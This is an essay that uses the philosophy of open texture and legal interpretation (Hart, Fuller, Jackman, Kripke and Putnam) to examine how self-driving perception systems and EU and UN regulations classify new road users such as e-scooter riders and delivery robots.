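In one of Waismann's examples, someone checks that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and making it purr. Later the animal grows gigantic, or dies and comes back to life. It could be an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species, and the way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle which.

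*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. So somebody could know an e-scooter rider's exact speed, posture and motor power and still not know whether to call the rider a cyclist.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people waver over them in everyday use, and a more accurate rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. A more accurate rule can't remove open texture, because its author doesn't know what the next doubt will be about. Suppose a guideline from 2015 had defined a pedestrian as anyone moving at less than 15 km/h without a vehicle. The speed threshold would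 have settled how to classify joggers, but not whether a board with a small motor is a vehicle. The general reason, Margalit writes in *Open Texture*, is that nobody can envisage every situation in which a term might be used.

Gaps in a word's meaning often appear when features that used to occur together no longer always do. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from a philosophy dictionary. Adoption and stepmothers aside, the woman who produced the egg nearly always carried the child and brought it up too. Reproductive medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child, and the old word doesn't determine which of them is the real mother.

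The category "pedestrian" also combines features that usually occurred together. An upright, unprotected person at the edge of the road usually moved at walking pace and could stop within a step. E-scooter riders are upright and unprotected, but they move faster and need more distance to stop. Delivery robots use sidewalks at roughly walking pace but carry no one who could be hurt.

The old label sets were not necessarily badly written. Shapiro and Roberts call a term clear if it is well defined in the situations where people use it, and precise if it is well defined in every possible situation. Few words outside mathematics are precise in this sense. "Pedestrian" was clear enough on most streets in 2015, and it became less clear when rental companies introduced e-scooters.

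They also describe three ways a community can deal with a new case, and dataset teams have used all of them. It can decide whether an existing term covers the case, as Waymo did when it put scooter riders in the pedestrian class. It can let a word take on several meanings, as has happened with "pedestrian" across datasets. Or it can coin a new term, such as "e-scooter rider".

Ben-Yami, who traces Waismann's idea to Wittgenstein, argues that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters for labelling. If two annotators disagree about a blurred figure 80 metres away, a sharper image would show whether it is riding a scooter. But if they disagree about a rider in full view because their guideline doesn't mention scooters, a better image won't help, and somebody has to make a rule. A detector's confidence of 0.60 could reflect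 either problem.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of how to decide such cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't communicate with it. He called the debatable cases around this core the penumbra. They share some features with the standard case and lack others.

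Hart expected human inventions to keep producing such cases. When one appears, he wrote, the classifier, by which he meant a person, typically a judge, has to make a decision "which is not dictated to him". The decision can't be made by logic alone, because logic only shows what follows once somebody has chosen an interpretation. A good decision depends on what the rule is meant to achieve, and somebody has to take responsibility for the decision.

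Hart also described how to do this badly. A judge might pick out three features of a standard vehicle and treat them as the definition in every context, whatever the consequences. Hart's three were that people normally use it on land, it can carry a person and it can propel itself. He applied this test to the toy car, the bicycle and the aeroplane. The other rows in the table apply it to newer machines and, for comparison, to an unpowered scooter.

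| Object | Used on land | Can carry a person | Propels itself | A vehicle by this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric toy car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aeroplane | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kick scooter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E-scooter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-wheel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery robot | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The test bans a child's toy car from the park and lets in a 35-kilogram delivery robot. It may classify e-scooters correctly, but only by luck, because whoever chose the three features wasn't thinking about how scooters affect people out for a walk. A definition can be precise about a new machine and still classify it badly, as happened to one-wheels under Germany's rule that small electric vehicles must have a bar to hold.

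Hart considers it a lesser fault to take a word's meaning from another area of law without asking whether it suits the case. Dataset teams do this too. Rasch and Pai count tricycles as bicycles because Swedish vehicle classification does. That is harmless if tricycles move much like bicycles, but a one-wheel's legal class would be a poor predictor of its path.

If Hart is right, someone had to decide how to classify e-scooter riders, most naturally whoever wrote the annotation guideline. If the guideline doesn't cover them, each annotator decides in a few seconds. If the training images contain no scooters, nobody makes the decision, but the trained network still produces an output for any image. Open texture, the uncertainty about whether a general term covers a new case, therefore exists only in the guideline.

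### A truck on a pedestal

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought Hart had underestimated how much purpose matters. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagines that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it's an eyesore and object that the rule forbids vehicles.

In ordinary speech the truck is clearly a vehicle, so Hart's account seems to put it in the core, where the rule should apply without further thought. But a truck on a pedestal makes no noise and doesn't run anyone over. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller had little reason to dispute the idea of a penumbra. He objected to the idea that language alone determines the core. Fuller thought the rule seems easy to apply to an ordinary car only because a noisy car would have to stay out whether the rule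 was meant to keep the park quiet or people safe.

Even when a road user looks like a standard case, the correct treatment can depend on what the label is for. For example, a refuse collector standing on the rear step of a lorry moving at 30 km/h is an adult, upright and unprotected, with both feet on a flat surface, so a detector may well output "pedestrian" with high confidence. That label is fine for estimating how badly a collision would hurt the collector, but it's useless for predicting motion, because the collector goes wherever the lorry goes.

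Fuller's second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Fuller suggests that a judge could faithfully apply the law by fining the man who was awake. Similar reasoning supports the rule that a motionless rider at a red light is still an e-scooter rider, whereas someone walking with a scooter is a pedestrian, because what the person is about to do matters more than whether they are moving on the scooter at that instant.

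Elsewhere in his reply, Fuller gives the unfinished sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to". If it ends with "the head nurse", the improvements are in patients' health. If it ends with "the Town Planning Authority", they are probably buildings. Readers can't interpret the word until they know who will receive the report and why. A detector reports its labels to other software, so a developer can ask which software receives the label "pedestrian" and what it uses the label for. Prediction software needs a label that indicates how the person can move, while a planner weighing a collision against hard braking needs one that indicates how easily the person could be hurt. "Pedestrian" is therefore a reasonable label for an e-scooter rider when it is used to judge injury risk, but a bad one when it is used to predict movement.

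A delivery robot moves much like a pedestrian but can't be hurt, whereas an e-scooter rider can be hurt but doesn't move like a pedestrian. A developer who uses one label both to predict how a road user will move and to judge whether it can be hurt will get one of them wrong.

Hart objected to the suggestion that a rule's aims are "latent" in the rule and therefore part of it. He thought this made every question look like one from the penumbra, as if nothing were ever settled, and he argued that there can be borderline cases only if there are lines. His point holds to some extent for annotation. Someone who labels thousands of images can't consider the dataset's purpose for each one, and two annotators who tried would probably disagree more often than two who followed a fixed rule. Fuller's approach seems better for writing an annotation guideline, but Hart's better describes what annotators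 need when they use it.

### Islanders who see an aeroplane

If people have to decide new cases, their decision may depend on an accident such as where they first meet one. Mark Wilson, an American philosopher, made this argument with a story in his 1982 article *Predicate Meets Property*. Jackman (1999) retells the story with an islander named Edwin in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*.

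On Edwin's island, all birds fly and nothing else does. His people have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Then an aeroplane arrives, and how Edwin classifies it depends on where he is when he sees it.

If Edwin first sees the plane in the air, he calls it an ave because it flies. When it lands and he sees that it's a machine, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he can tell that it isn't alive, so he doesn't call it an ave. When it later takes off, he concludes that some things other than aves can fly. (*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, an unsigned manuscript that criticises Jackman, uses a crashed plane instead.) In both cases, Edwin believes that he is using the word as he always has.

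The first encounter matters because it determines which belief is more firmly held when the two conflict. Either way of resolving the conflict keeps about the same amount of the earlier usage, so neither is a mistake. The need to keep earlier usage also limits how much an accident of first encounter can change a word's meaning. Edwin couldn't have decided that "ave" meant "tree" without giving up nearly everything he used to say about aves.

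Waymo and Euro NCAP classified e-scooters differently, but each may have seen its choice as a simple continuation of existing practice. Waymo's guideline mentions e-scooters in brackets after "kick scooters", which suggests that Waymo thought of an e-scooter as a kick scooter with a motor. Kick scooters are common on sidewalks and often ridden by children, so the pedestrian class would have seemed natural. Euro NCAP's protocol adds the stand-up scooter as a variation on its cyclist tests. Neither document describes how the choice was made, so this explanation is a guess.

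How an annotator classifies delivery robots could depend on whether the first one they see is moving. An annotator who first sees one halfway across a road will probably think of it as something that travels, while another who first sees one parked outside a restaurant might group it with bins and boxes. Order affects a neural network less, since developers usually shuffle its training images, but the proportion that show robots moving rather than parked still matters.

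Jackman argues, more controversially, that later usage can help determine what a word meant earlier, a view known as temporal externalism. His real-life example is the name "Grant's zebra", which naturalists introduced around 1820 for a zebra from Kenya. A few years later they gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to another type from what is now Zimbabwe, then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe don't, so on Jackman's view, whether someone in 1820 spoke truly in saying that Grant's zebra has striped feet depends on the order in which people later explored Africa.

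Jackman argues that this doesn't require the future to change the past. A 1995 prediction that Clinton would win the 1996 election was true because he later won, but his win didn't cause anything in 1995. In Jackman's view, a word belongs to a practice that extends over time, and its later use is part of that practice.

An objection in the unsigned manuscript is that if Edwin has always meant the same thing by "ave", he must have had a stable belief about it that already left room for events he couldn't foresee. According to the manuscript, temporal externalists don't explain how such a belief connects to those events. Jackman himself concedes that many people, perhaps most, resist the idea that a word's meaning in 1820 could depend on what naturalists did in 1823. But a reader can reject his claim about what the word meant in the past and still accept Wilson's point that the first encounter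 can settle how people use a word from then on.

### Gold and traffic

The opposing view is that a word can apply to a definite set of things, called its extension, before anyone knows where the boundary of that set lies. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1970s for natural kinds such as gold and water. On their account, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call gold, which chemists later found to be having 79 protons in each atom. Someone in 1700 who took a lump of pyrite for gold was therefore mistaken, even though nobody yet knew about protons.

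Waismann used gold as an example of open texture, asking what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts report that the usual view today follows Kripke and Putnam, because scientific research can settle such cases. They take no position themselves, but ask how anyone can tell whether a word is supposed to pick out a natural kind, and who supposes this.

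If nature fixed traffic categories, as it fixes what counts as gold, e-scooter riders would have belonged to one all along, and engineers would only have to discover which. They would naturally start with how the vehicles work. Bicycles and e-scooters both have two wheels in line, and their riders stay upright largely by steering, so it might seem that e-scooter riders have always been cyclists.

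But motorcyclists also balance by steering, and people on tricycles don't. If balance is the hidden nature of cyclists, then motorcyclists have always been cyclists and tricycle riders never have. Choosing human power instead includes tricycle riders and excludes e-scooter riders. Both physical differences are real, but physics gives no reason to prefer one over the other for classifying traffic.

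Shapiro and Roberts make the same point with tomatoes, which belong with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in biology. Putnam agreed that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, although he gave priority to the interests of science. Chemists, jewellers and banks all have reason to care about the same property of gold, but an insurer, a cycle-path planner and the developer of a motion model have reasons to care about different properties of road users.

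Artefacts seem less likely than metals to have a hidden nature. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitive that words such as "car", "chair" and "house" have open texture. What a maker intended an artefact for may not reveal its nature, because people often use machines in other ways. The English High Court gave this as a reason to treat the Segway as a motor vehicle, although its manufacturer said it wasn't meant for roads.

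"Pedestrian" and "cyclist" are words for roles, which a person can take up and drop several times on one trip. Somebody who steps off a scooter to push it across a junction becomes a pedestrian, although the person and the machine are the same. A machine can therefore be older than the role of its rider. The Autoped was a motorised stand-up scooter in 1915, but there were too few of them for drivers to need separate expectations about their riders. A delivery robot is a new machine that takes over part of an old role, that of a person carrying shopping across the road.

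A better argument that the category was fixed beforehand relies on ordinary usage rather than hidden natures. If asked in 2015 about somebody riding a motorised board at 20 km/h, most English speakers would probably have said that the person was not a pedestrian, and many would have said not a cyclist either. If so, scooter riders already fell outside both categories, which would make them a new kind of road user by elimination.

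This argument may well be right about the ordinary words, though people do call wheelchair users pedestrians, so being on foot isn't a strict requirement. But it doesn't help an annotator who has to choose "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vehicle" for somebody who fits none of them well. A dataset label is also a technical term that the people writing a guideline can define as they like, so Waymo's annotators aren't misusing English when they label a scooter rider "pedestrian".

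### Was the detector wrong in 2018?

The three answers give different verdicts on a detector that labelled an e-scooter rider "pedestrian" in 2018.

| Answer | E-scooter rider | Delivery robot | Was "pedestrian" a mistake for the rider in 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The category was fixed beforehand | In or out of each class already, whether or not anyone knew | The same | Yes, if riders were outside the class, even if nobody could have shown it |
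| People decided it later | Open until a guideline or law settled it | Still open in many datasets | Neither correct nor mistaken at the time |
| It depends on the purpose | Like a pedestrian for injury, closer to a cyclist for motion | Like debris for injury, closer to a pedestrian for motion | Yes for predicting motion, no for estimating injury |

The verdict in the middle row is hard to accept. If it was an open question in 2018 whether scooter riders were pedestrians, then a car that classified a rider as a pedestrian and hit them did not misclassify them. A manufacturer could use this as an excuse, arguing that its detector made no error because there was no correct answer.

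Jackman's theory can avoid this problem because it allows a question to be open at the time and settled in retrospect. If everyone later agreed that scooter riders are a separate kind of road user, people could then say that the 2018 label had been wrong all along.

Jackman argues in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* that a later change in usage affects what a word meant earlier only if people made the change because they had learned something, not for practical reasons. Germany's decision to let scooter riders use the cyclists' green arrow looks practical, so it wouldn't make a label from 2018 wrong. The same goes for a benchmark's decision to drop a class because it has too few examples.

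Judging in retrospect what "pedestrian" meant in 2018 also requires a settled, shared usage, which driving lacks. In 2026, Waymo's published labels group scooter riders with pedestrians, Euro NCAP treats them as variants of cyclists, and Rasch and Pai give them their own class. Driving has many communities that have settled the question in different ways, unlike Edwin's island, where a single community used one word.

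A label can still be wrong by the standard of a particular dataset. Waymo's labels count scooter riders as pedestrians, so a detector trained on them is correct to do the same. That label would be wrong for a detector trained on *Argoverse 2*, which has a "wheeled rider" class. This is easy to check, but the check only measures whether the detector follows the dataset's labeling guideline. It doesn't work for cases the guideline doesn't cover, and it can't show that the guideline is bad.

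### Errors measured in metres

The manufacturer's excuse fails because a car predicts where a road user will be as well as classifying it, and that prediction can be wrong whatever people decide to call the road user. If the software assumes a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second for a rider doing 20 km/h, its prediction is 8.3 metres short after two seconds. The error was just as large in 2018, and later guidelines or court rulings don't change it.

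Fuller comes close to this reply when he complains that Hart makes a judge sound like a library clerk. A clerk's job is finished once he has decided where to shelve a book, but a judge who has labelled a case still has to do something about it. Similarly, a car that has labelled what it detects still has to brake or keep going.

Software can also mislabel a rider but predict the motion correctly, or the reverse. If it labels a rider creeping through a crowd at 5 km/h as a pedestrian, its motion prediction will still be almost exactly right. If it labels a rider correctly and assumes 20 km/h, but the rider is doing 25, the prediction is 2.8 metres short after two seconds. Labelling a 20 km/h rider as a cyclist and assuming 15 km/h gives an error of the same size.

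One objection is that judging predictions that involve probabilities still requires categories. Say a detector has labelled 1,000 people as pedestrians and ten of them are on scooters. The prediction software gives each person a 1% chance of moving faster than 15 km/h, and exactly the ten riders do. Over the whole group, the forecast matches the outcome exactly. It looks terrible only if the riders are considered separately, because all ten did something the software gave a 1% chance. A critic therefore seems to need a category of scooter riders to call the forecast bad.

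The critic needs a group, but it doesn't have to be a recognised kind of road user. It could be everyone with wheels under their feet, or everyone whose outline is wider at the ground than a walker's. If the sensors could distinguish such a group, and forecasts improve when the software treats it separately, the developer had a reason to treat it separately, whatever its members were called. People can discover whether a grouping improves forecasts. Scooter riders already moved faster than people on foot in 2018, so Kripke and Putnam's picture of facts waiting for discovery applies to how riders move, even if it doesn't apply to what kind of road user they are.

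A car has to account for more than how other road users will move, because two that move in exactly the same way can have different rights at a crossing. If a car predicts that a stationary delivery robot will stay where it is and the robot rolls 1.8 metres into the lane, the prediction was wrong, even if no dataset has a class for delivery robots. Somebody has to decide separately whether the car should have given way to the robot.

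## Can a requirement cover road users that do not exist yet?

A requirement can cover future road users if it doesn't depend on what people call them. "Detect every pedestrian and cyclist" doesn't clearly cover someone on an e-scooter, whereas "don't drive into anything" does. However, before a car goes on sale, a regulator can test the narrower rule but only part of the broader one. EU law combines the two approaches. A UN regulation that could take effect in early 2027 relies more on manufacturers to manage safety and monitor their vehicles on the road.

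### Situations, objects and errors

A requirement on perception needs a set of situations in which it applies, a predicate that picks out the objects it covers, and a limit on errors. A predicate is a condition that each object either meets or doesn't, such as "is a pedestrian". In simple notation:

for every situation in S and every object o in it, if P(o), then the chance of missing o is at most ε

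S might be city streets in daylight, with objects up to 40 metres away, and ε might be one in a thousand.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes these parts in more detail. For pedestrians, the developer may have to specify pose, size, movement and activity, along with anything that makes people harder to detect in the places the car will drive, such as poor light or unusual clothing. The developer then sets the distance at which the system must detect a pedestrian, how uncertain it may be and how long it may take. These limits vary between scenarios and depend on the crash risk an error would create.

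Physics can supply many of the numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. For road users who move into the car's lane, it has a table of how many seconds before a collision the car needs in order to avoid it. The values fit the formula

t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is how much faster the car is going than the other road user, β is its maximum deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. Say a car is going 30 km/h faster than a cyclist who swerves into its lane. If the collision is more than 0.94 seconds away, and the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before swerving, the car has to avoid it.

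An engineer can measure every quantity in this formula. But the rule applies to "vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists", and no measurement shows which of these categories a one-wheel rider belongs to.

### Why nobody can prove that a detector recognises pedestrians

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a set, including inputs they never tried, but they must first describe the set and the correct behaviour mathematically. *Generate and Verify* (2020) calls this impossible for a property such as correctly classifying pedestrians. To a computer, an image is a long list of pixel values, and nobody can write down which lists show a pedestrian.

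Researchers get around this by replacing the predicate with something a computer can calculate. *Generate and Verify* trains one network to produce images from a description of the scene, then checks the perception network on the images that the first network can produce. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) use a driving simulator instead. Their proof covers every case the simulator could generate, which is much stronger than a test on a sample of images, but it doesn't cover e-scooters if the simulator has none. So far they have applied the method only to a toy version of a car's perception system.

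*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to define the objects named in a requirement. Suppose a car has to slow down whenever a stop sign appears in its front camera. A separate network learns to recognise stop signs, and software then checks that the car's own network outputs a command to slow down whenever the separate network detects one. The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these reference networks, so all manufacturers would work to the same definition of "pedestrian". But if the regulator had trained its reference network in 2015, every car approved with it would have the same gap for e-scooters.

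*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) replaces a written definition of the input condition with a yes-or-no classifier that must correctly classify all of its labelled training examples. If annotators have labelled scooter riders as pedestrians, the proof treats them as pedestrians too.

Another approach is to make the whole vehicle safe despite errors in perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would be safe if perception were perfect, and addresses how to correct the output of a real perception module so that the vehicle stays safe. It uses "perception contracts", which limit how far the module's output may be from the true values. Engineers can check a contract in advance, but they can't use one directly to monitor a vehicle on the road, because the vehicle has no access to the true values. The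 distance to an e-scooter rider has a true value, but if "pedestrian" has open texture, the rider's class may not have one until somebody decides whether the word covers e-scooter riders.

### Requiring a list of classes

A regulator can choose among several kinds of predicate. A good way to compare them is to ask whether a rule written in 2015 would have covered an e-scooter rider, a one-wheel rider and a delivery robot. The most familiar kind is a list:

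if class(o) is one of car, motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian, the system must detect o and report its class

This requirement covers an e-scooter rider only if somebody decides the rider belongs to a listed class. If they choose "pedestrian", a detector can comply by labelling the rider a pedestrian, even though that label suggests the wrong speed. One-wheel riders need a similar decision, which is less likely to be made because there are so few of these riders. Delivery robots aren't covered, so a car that detected none of them would still comply.

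The best argument for lists is that authorities can test and enforce them, whereas a rule that only required manufacturers to be safe around everybody would be much harder to enforce. A laboratory can pull a dummy across a track, the manufacturer knows in advance what its car must do, and either side can repeat a disputed test. Under the European Commission's rules, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h has to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h, and the approval tests include targets crossing at these speeds.

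A list also allows statistical tests. If a detector misses nobody in n independent encounters, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Apurv and colleagues tested their e-scooter detector on 12 encounters, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the miss rate was below 22%. And nobody can collect a single real encounter with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

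A list of known road users can also suit a new type badly. The EU rules strictly require a car to avoid hitting a crossing pedestrian or cyclist only up to a set speed for each, and an e-scooter rider at 20 km/h exceeds both speeds. Above those speeds, if the car can no longer avoid a collision, it may try to reduce the impact instead, provided the manufacturer can show that this is safer. The strict duty to avoid a collision therefore wouldn't cover this rider, whether classed as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

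Legislators can leave a list of road users open. The EU rules require a car to respond to road users "such as motorcycles, bicycles, scooters, wheelchair users, pedestrians", and do not limit the relevant objects to those named. (The kind of scooter isn't specified.) This open wording covers one-wheel riders and delivery robots in principle. But an open list loses much of its advantage because it doesn't specify how to test a car's response to the road users it leaves out.

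The same rules include an example of how manufacturers can work out test scenarios. The example lists "other dynamic objects (e.g. shopping carts)", which may stand in the lane or move into it, and a delivery robot would fit this category. But the example's table of suitable responses covers only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. An authority can ask for additional tests, including one with a delivery robot, but someone would have to think of that test first.

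### Requiring cars to avoid anything large enough

A requirement based on geometry doesn't need classes:

if size(o) is at least s, the car must not touch o

If s is a height of 30 centimetres, the rule covers all three newcomers, and class-agnostic detection could find them without a label. But no car can always comply. A car at 50 km/h can't stop for a robot that rolls into the road 5 metres ahead, so the rule needs exceptions. Those exceptions depend on how an object can move as well as on its size.

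EU law now has a rule close to this for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the car to "avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles" in its path or moving into it. This requirement replaces the limits of 5 and 15 km/h, so it makes no difference whether an e-scooter rider counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

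A rule this strict is realistic mainly because the cars are slow. If a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops within 2 metres from 10 km/h, 10 metres from 30 km/h and 32 metres from 60 km/h. A manufacturer can also set a lower maximum speed for narrow car parks. The amendment is meant to let manufacturers sell these cars in unlimited numbers, whereas other fully automated vehicles have been limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year.

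The tests account for size by using the "smallest relevant object". Testers place it on the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. They also place it around the parked car to check that the car doesn't set off. Using a dummy lying on the ground in the parked-car test would come close to testing for the defect Zoox found in its robotaxis.

However, the manufacturer specifies the object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". The requirement therefore depends partly on what the system can detect. It also relies again on a category, "vulnerable road user", that somebody has to interpret.

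Size is a poor guide to whether a car should brake. A person lying in the road may be lower than an empty cardboard box. The general EU rules include a test to check that a car doesn't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch. They also list a fallen scooter among the objects a car can't drive over, although the scooter may be no higher than the branch. A rule based only on size would also treat a delivery robot like a person of the same height, which could lead to the kind of hard braking that injured bus passengers in Tallinn.

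Unlike a list of road users, a requirement based on geometry can be tested with objects that no developer has seen. Testers could build a dozen unusual machines, keep the designs secret until the test and check whether the car avoids them. A dozen machines can't represent every future one, but passing would be better evidence of how the car handles new road users than passing another test with a standard pedestrian dummy.

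### Requiring cars to measure what matters

A functional requirement describes objects by properties that affect a collision:

for every object o, report its speed, its approximate mass, whether it has an exposed person on it and whether it can move by itself

The planner would then have to act on these properties. The masses in the table are rough estimates that include an adult rider.

| Property | E-scooter rider | One-wheel rider | Delivery robot |
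|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often about 20 km/h, up to 45 km/h | Depends on the model | 5 to 10 km/h |
| Mass | 90 kg | 90 kg | 35 kg for Starship's |
| Exposed person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can move by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This requirement covers all three without waiting for anyone to name them, and it separates the robot from the two riders.

Only speed is easy to measure, though. A car can't weigh an object, and a robot waiting at the kerb gives no sign that it can move. A detector also has to learn from labelled images whether an object has an exposed person on it, so the original problem remains. It is milder here because somebody on an unfamiliar board still has a head, arms and legs like those in the training images.

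The EU's parking rules already classify objects partly by function. A permanent object can't be moved, a static object could move but currently isn't, and a dynamic object is moving. A waiting delivery robot therefore counts as a static object, as does an abandoned shopping cart.

Functional definitions also depend on which properties their writers choose, and a new machine can make those choices wrong, as one-wheels did with Germany's holding-bar rule. In 2015, nearly everything that moved under its own power on a street had a person in it or on it. Someone writing a requirement then could reasonably have treated self-movement as a sign that somebody might get hurt, and delivery robots would have made that rule wrong. "Exposed" could fail next, because a pedal car with a thin plastic shell encloses its rider but gives almost no protection.

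UN experts ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to define "other road user". One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would cover any entity that uses publicly accessible road infrastructure. This includes both people who know the traffic rules and "other sentient entities" that may behave less predictably, such as children and animals. The broad wording seems to cover a delivery robot that uses public roads, but the robot fits neither group well because it isn't sentient.

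In May 2026, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

### Requiring manufacturers to keep up

A requirement can also apply to the manufacturer instead of the detector:

if a new kind of road user k appears at time t, the system must handle k by time t + T

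A requirement with a deadline that runs from the appearance of a new kind of road user can eventually cover any newcomer, but the regulator has to decide when a new kind has "appeared" and how long the deadline should be. If e-scooters had counted as appearing with Bird's first fleet in September 2017, a one-year deadline would have ended in September 2018, in the middle of the e-scooter boom. One-wheels might never become common enough to count. Delivery robots might not count either if the rule were based on injuries, because they rarely hurt anybody.

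The European Commission's 2022 rules contain a version of this duty without a value for T. Manufacturers must have processes to keep a system safe over its lifetime, for example by managing "new traffic scenarios". They also need processes for handling safety gaps after registration and must "update the vehicles if necessary". The certificate for these processes is valid for up to three years, so an authority will review them from time to time, but the rules set no deadline for a manufacturer's cars to recognise a new machine.

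Under another clause, on unforeseen behaviour, the values manufacturers choose for critical scenarios, such as speeds, "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". That is a good reason to test with an e-scooter rider at 45 km/h even if every rider in the database is slower, but it doesn't require manufacturers to imagine a new kind of vehicle.

The car may not detect that a new kind of road user has appeared. EU rules require it to detect when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and they list rain, fog, light, road type and several others, but not the kinds of road user present. A detector that treats a new machine as background may also leave no record of it, so the manufacturer needs other sources, such as collision reports and new vehicle laws.

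Before sale, an authority can check that a manufacturer has a monitoring process and that its staff follow it, but not that they will notice the next new vehicle in time. The authority could get better evidence from a drill, sending an unfamiliar machine through an area where the manufacturer's test cars drive and measuring how long the manufacturer takes to notice it and correct the software. Zoox corrected its robotaxis within two weeks, but a manufacturer whose customers have to visit a workshop for the update would need much longer.

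| Requirement | E-scooter rider | One-wheel rider | Delivery robot | Can an authority verify it before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of classes | Only if somebody assigns a class | Only if somebody assigns a class | No | Yes, for the listed classes |
| Geometry | Yes, as an obstacle | Yes, as an obstacle | Yes, but as if it were a person | Partly, with a sample of shapes |
| Function | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the car can tell that it moves | Yes for speed, partly for the rest |
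| Process | After a delay | Perhaps never | Perhaps never | Only that the process exists |

A combination of two requirements is probably best. A rule against hitting large objects could protect new kinds of road users from the day they appear, at least at low speeds. At higher speeds, where a car has to predict movement well ahead, a list of tested classes is more reliable. The regulator could give manufacturers a deadline for handling each class it adds to the list.

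### Where the UN regulation stands

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules consist of two texts under separate international agreements. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was still pending in early December 2026 and could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

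The other is a Global Technical Regulation under an agreement that includes the US. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt some or all of it. A country that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

The central principle of the draft global regulation is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This principle doesn't depend on a list of road user classes, so it also applies to road users that appear later. A careful driver who had never seen a delivery robot would probably slow down on meeting one. To test whether a system meets the principle, an authority could show invented machines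 to people in a driving simulator and to the car's software, then compare their reactions.

A comparison based on total deaths would be much less useful for new kinds of road users. The EU rules suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take about eight years to reach that, and new kinds of vehicles could appear and disappear in that time. A car could also be very dangerous to one-wheel riders but barely affect the total, because it would meet so few of them. The EU rules also require a comparison for each safety-relevant scenario, which helps if someone has written a scenario that includes a one-wheel.

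The UN texts emphasize process more than lists. Japan's representative explained at a meeting reported by GlobalAutoRegs that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and on-road monitoring than on strict tests. Manufacturers still have to test, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a combination of virtual, track and road testing.

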